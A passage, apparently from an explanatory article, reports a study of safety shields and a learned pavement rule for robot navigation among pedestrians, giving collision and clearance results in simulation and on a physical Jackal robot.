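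The shield's effect also depends on the policy. PointNav has a memory of its recent actions, so when the shield substitutes a different action, this memory no longer matches what the robot did. With a strict shield, its success rate fell by 4.3 percentage points. Nukapotula and colleagues recovered most of this by setting α to 0.05, so that the shield overrides the policy only when the safety advantage is large enough. The smaller network has no memory and did not need this adjustment.

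### In a simulated factory and on a physical robot

Nukapotula and colleagues also used the pavement rule to check planned routes in a simulated factory, where a wheeled robot called a Jackal carried out five missions among 9 to 15 walking pedestrians. The robot had one collision across the five missions, when a dense group left it without a permitted route. In three of the five, it came within 0.40 m of a pedestrian, closer than any clearance limit in the learned rule allows. Checking a route in advance cannot guarantee clearance when people keep moving. With 50 pedestrians, the robot averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

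In four other simulated runs, a separate monitor triggered a new plan whenever someone was closer than 1.25 m. The learned rule recorded no violations in those runs, so it would not have triggered any new plans.

The experiments with a physical Jackal robot in an office also relied on a geometric monitor with a hand-set limit of 1.00 m. When a person stepped into the robot's path, the system marked the spot as blocked and sent a new navigation command, typically within 220 milliseconds. It did this 28 times in six runs without contact, although the monitor once measured a clearance of only 2.5 cm. The learned rule triggered none of these responses, so the office runs are evidence only for the replanning system.
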